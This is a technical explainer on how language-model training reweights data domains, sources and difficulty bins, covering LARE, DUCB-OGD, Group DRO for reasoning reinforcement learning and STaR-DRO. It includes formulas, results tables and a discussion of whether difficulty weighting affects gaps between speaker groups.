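Temperature sampling raises each language's share of the training text to the power 1/T, then rescales the shares so they sum to 1. A T of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and a very large T makes them nearly equal. Several multilingual models have used a T of 3.33. If one language makes up 1% of the text and another makes up 99%, this raises the rare language's share to about 20%. The model then trains on each document in the rare language about 20 times as often, which can lead to overfitting. UniMax, another sampling rule, limits how many times each language's text is repeated.

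A second shortcut is to find good weights with a small proxy model and then use them to train the large one. DoReMi did this in 2023 with a version of Group DRO, giving more weight to domains where the proxy model's loss was furthest above a reference model's. Chen and colleagues point out that such methods assume the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one.

### Giving high-loss domains less weight

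A more recent method, LARE, changes the weight of each domain's loss without changing how much of its text the model reads. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, use the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\ell_i^{-1/2}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \ell_j^{-1/2}}$$

where ℓ_i is a running average of the loss on domain i and π_i is the domain's share of the words that the model learns to predict. Unlike Group DRO, this gives less weight to a domain with a higher loss. Li and colleagues justify the square root with a simple classification model, in which the random noise in the training updates grows with the square root of the loss.

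They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. By the end, mathematics had 2.4 times the weight of general knowledge, which means the loss on general knowledge was nearly six times the loss on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 39.8% on school mathematics problems and from 31.4% to 32.2% on a test of general knowledge.

Upsampling mathematics would have left less room for general knowledge in a fixed amount of training. Weighting avoids this, which is a reason to prefer it here, although An and colleagues found upsampling more stable in small models.

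The table shows the largest test, on 240 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with code as a third domain.

| Test | Equal weights | LARE |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.7% | 46.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 15.8% | 24.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 17.7% | 24.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 9.8% | 15.4% |

Each figure comes from a single run. All five gains were larger than they were with half as much training, so the effect of the weights had not faded the way it can in networks that fit every training example.

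Li and colleagues say that they did not evaluate how the weights affect bias, and that their results are not evidence of better fairness. The effect is worth checking because LARE would reduce the influence of texts in a minority dialect if they formed their own domain and had a high loss, whereas Group DRO would increase it. If the same texts were part of a larger domain, both methods would treat them like the rest of that domain.

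### Following the worst source after pretraining

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on several sources of examples, preferences or problems. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* that the worst source changed often, on average 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in preference training and 20 in reinforcement learning.

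Their method, DUCB-OGD, trains on one source at a time. It picks the source k with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_k + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N_k}}$$

where μ̂_k is a running average of the source's loss, N_k counts its recent batches and c is a constant. N_k shrinks whenever the method picks another source. If it falls from 16 to 4, the second term doubles, so the method eventually returns to every source to check it again.

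The "regret" in the title is a gap added up over all training steps. At each step, the gap is the difference between the model's loss on its current worst source and the lowest worst-source loss that any single model could achieve. For K sources and T steps, Zang and colleagues prove that the average gap per step shrinks roughly in proportion to (K/T)^(1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes convex losses, which language models do not have.

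The table shows accuracy on the worst source, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Training | Model | Equal sampling | DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5, 7B | 27.2% (39.4%) | 28.5% (37.9%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, 8B | 22.1% (26.0%) | 24.2% (25.3%) |
| Preference training | Qwen2.5, 3B | 76.8% (80.5%) | 79.3% (81.6%) |
| Preference training | Llama 3.2, 3B | 73.8% (81.1%) | 77.4% (81.9%) |
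| Reinforcement learning, puzzles | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 18.9% (29.0%) | 21.8% (28.7%) |
| Reinforcement learning, common sense | GLM4, 9B | 77.9% (84.1%) | 84.9% (87.7%) |

The worst source improved in every case, but the average fell in three. Supervised fine-tuning used only two tests, mathematics and following instructions. Judging from the averages, the better score with Qwen2.5 fell by about 4.3 points while the worse one rose by 1.4.

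Like Group DRO, the method can train too much on a source that is hard for any model. AutoMixAlign, an earlier method, avoids this by using excess loss, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of a specialist model for each source. One version of AutoMixAlign did slightly better on preference training with Qwen2.5, at 80.3%, but training the specialists takes extra compute.

The sources in these tests were tasks and topics, such as code, science and multilingual text. Zang and colleagues mention that preference data can come from different populations of annotators, which the method could treat as sources, but they did not test this.

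### Levels of difficulty in reinforcement learning

To improve a model's reasoning, developers often let it attempt mathematics problems and reward correct answers. The standard method in Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, samples four answers to each problem. It then compares each answer's reward r_j with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the four:

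$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one of four answers is correct, it gets an A of 1.73 and the other three each get −0.58.

Panaganti and colleagues sort the problems into bins by how often at least one of eight answers is correct, and update the bins as the model improves. A problem changes bins only when its score passes the boundary by some margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth. Their first method gives each bin b a score S_b and a weight:

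$$S_b \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,S_b + \beta\,\bar\ell_b, \qquad w_b = e^{\eta S_b}$$

where ℓ̄_b is the bin's average loss in the current batch, β sets how quickly the score changes, and η sets how strongly it counts. The method limits both the scores and the weights, and multiplies each A by its bin's weight. Using the average loss rather than the total prevents common bins from dominating.

Late in training, the method gave the most weight to bins with success rates of 60% to 90%, not to the hardest ones. These problems are harder than those rates suggest. If eight independent attempts include a correct answer 75% of the time, a single attempt is correct only about 16% of the time. The hardest problems may have gained little weight because when all four answers are wrong, every A is zero, whatever the weight.

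More attempts can help with such problems because one might succeed. The second method therefore varies the number of answers per problem while keeping the average at four. In theory, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin's training signal. If two equally common bins have variances of 9 and 1, the first gets six answers per problem and the second gets two.

The table shows the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight, mostly on mathematics benchmarks.

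| Qwen3 model | Standard method | Weighted bins | Varied number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The paper reports these gains in relative terms, as 9% to 13%, which is about five to seven percentage points. They also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may inflate the results for all the methods.

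### Weights that collapse or barely change

In a smaller test by Panaganti and colleagues on the MATH dataset, accuracy on the worst group of problems was 33.9% with the standard method, 37.7% with an earlier form of Group DRO and 39.6% with their own. The earlier form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while theirs kept about 24 active.

*STaR-DRO* examines this problem in fine-tuning a model to label passages in messages between patients and healthcare providers. The groups were the nine codes used as labels, such as giving information or sharing a decision. If the weights change too fast, nearly all the weight moves to one group. If they change too slowly, or start changing too late, they stay almost equal and training resembles ERM.

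The method limits both problems by averaging each group's loss over time and converting its share of the weight, q_g, into a bounded multiplier:

$$m_g = 1 + (U-1)\left[\frac{G\,q_g - 1}{G-1}\right]_{+}^{\gamma}$$

G is the number of groups, U is the largest multiplier allowed, γ is a constant set to 0.75, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. With nine groups and U at 10, a group with 30% of the weight has a multiplier of 3.8, and any group with less than a ninth of the weight has a multiplier of 1. Dividing the training loss by the sum of the multipliers reduces the easy groups' share of the total, although the paper presents this method as a way to avoid downweighting them.

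On three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, standard Group DRO scored an average of 1.9 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning at assigning codes. STaR-DRO scored about 1.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the two larger models and almost the same on the smallest. On the 70-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning scored 79.2, Group DRO 80.0 and STaR-DRO 81.5.

Lower group losses did not guarantee better labels. On the 3-billion-parameter model, standard Group DRO reduced the average group loss from 0.328 to 0.301, but the score fell by 2.1 points. The groups were types of message content, so the results do not show whether the model labels messages from one group of patients less accurately than those from another.

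### When difficulty overlaps with a group of people

Weighting by difficulty could still reduce disparities if one group's questions are harder for the model. Suppose the model correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of native speakers' questions are easy, but only 20% of second-language speakers' questions are, its accuracy is 78% for the first group and 42% for the second. Raising accuracy on hard questions to 50% would narrow the gap from 36 to 24 percentage points.

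Suppose the model is ten points less accurate for second-language speakers than for native speakers on both easy and hard questions, and both groups ask the same mix of the two. Improving accuracy on hard questions equally for both groups would leave the gap at ten points.

Standard mathematics and programming benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases because they do not record who is asking. A direct test would measure the model's accuracy on the same questions in each of several dialects or languages, before and after reweighting.
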